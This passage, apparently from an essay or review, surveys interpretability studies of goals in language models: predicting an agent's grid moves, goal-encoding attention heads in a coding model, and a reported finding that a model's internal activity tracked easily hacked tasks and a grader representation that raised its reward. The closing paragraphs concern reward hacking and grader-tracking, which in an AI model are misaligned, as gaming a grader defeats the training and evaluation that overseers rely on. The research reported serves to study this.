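Other researchers have had more success studying a model's activity while it works than Rajcic and Søgaard had with stored weights. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) examined GPT-OSS-20B as it moved around a grid. A small network used the model's internal activity to predict its next move correctly 66 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing among four moves. Accuracy fell to 3.8 per cent for sequences of seven moves, still far above the roughly 0.006 per cent expected by chance. However, knowing a few of the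 model's planned moves does not by itself establish their purpose.

In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) came closer to identifying a purpose. They gave Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B lists of small programming jobs, such as checking whether any words in a list are palindromes. They found that the combined output of 122 attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in a text, indicated which job came next. Another run of the model could turn this output into an English description. Three tokens before the model began writing the relevant code, the description matched the upcoming job more than 90 per cent of the time.

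The researchers also copied the output into a run where the model was writing in a different programming language. The model usually carried out the copied job, using different code. The activity therefore cannot simply represent the next few symbols, which rules out one low-level candidate. This experiment goes further than recordings from a toad's brain, because the researchers could move one signal into a new setting and watch what it did there. But the model also has other routes, since it could still do most of the jobs when the researchers prevented the 122 heads from reading the job descriptions. Its performance fell sharply only when they did this to 250 heads.

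But these goals came from the prompt. Knowing that a model is about to check for palindromes does not tell us whether training gave it the goal of helping the user or of satisfying a grader. Evidence on that question would have to be about something that training produced. Højmark and colleagues describe one such finding, from Anthropic's work on Claude Fable 5. The model's internal activity differed between tasks that were easy to hack and tasks that were not, and the difference grew during training. When researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward.

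That last result bears on selection as well as on the learned goal. Suppressing the representation showed that it was contributing to reward, much as disabling a gene shows what the gene contributes. Training favours whatever increases reward, so this is evidence that training strengthened the representation because it helped the model score well. It doesn't show whether the representation was selected for tracking the grader or what counts as success on the task, because the two would nearly always have coincided in training.
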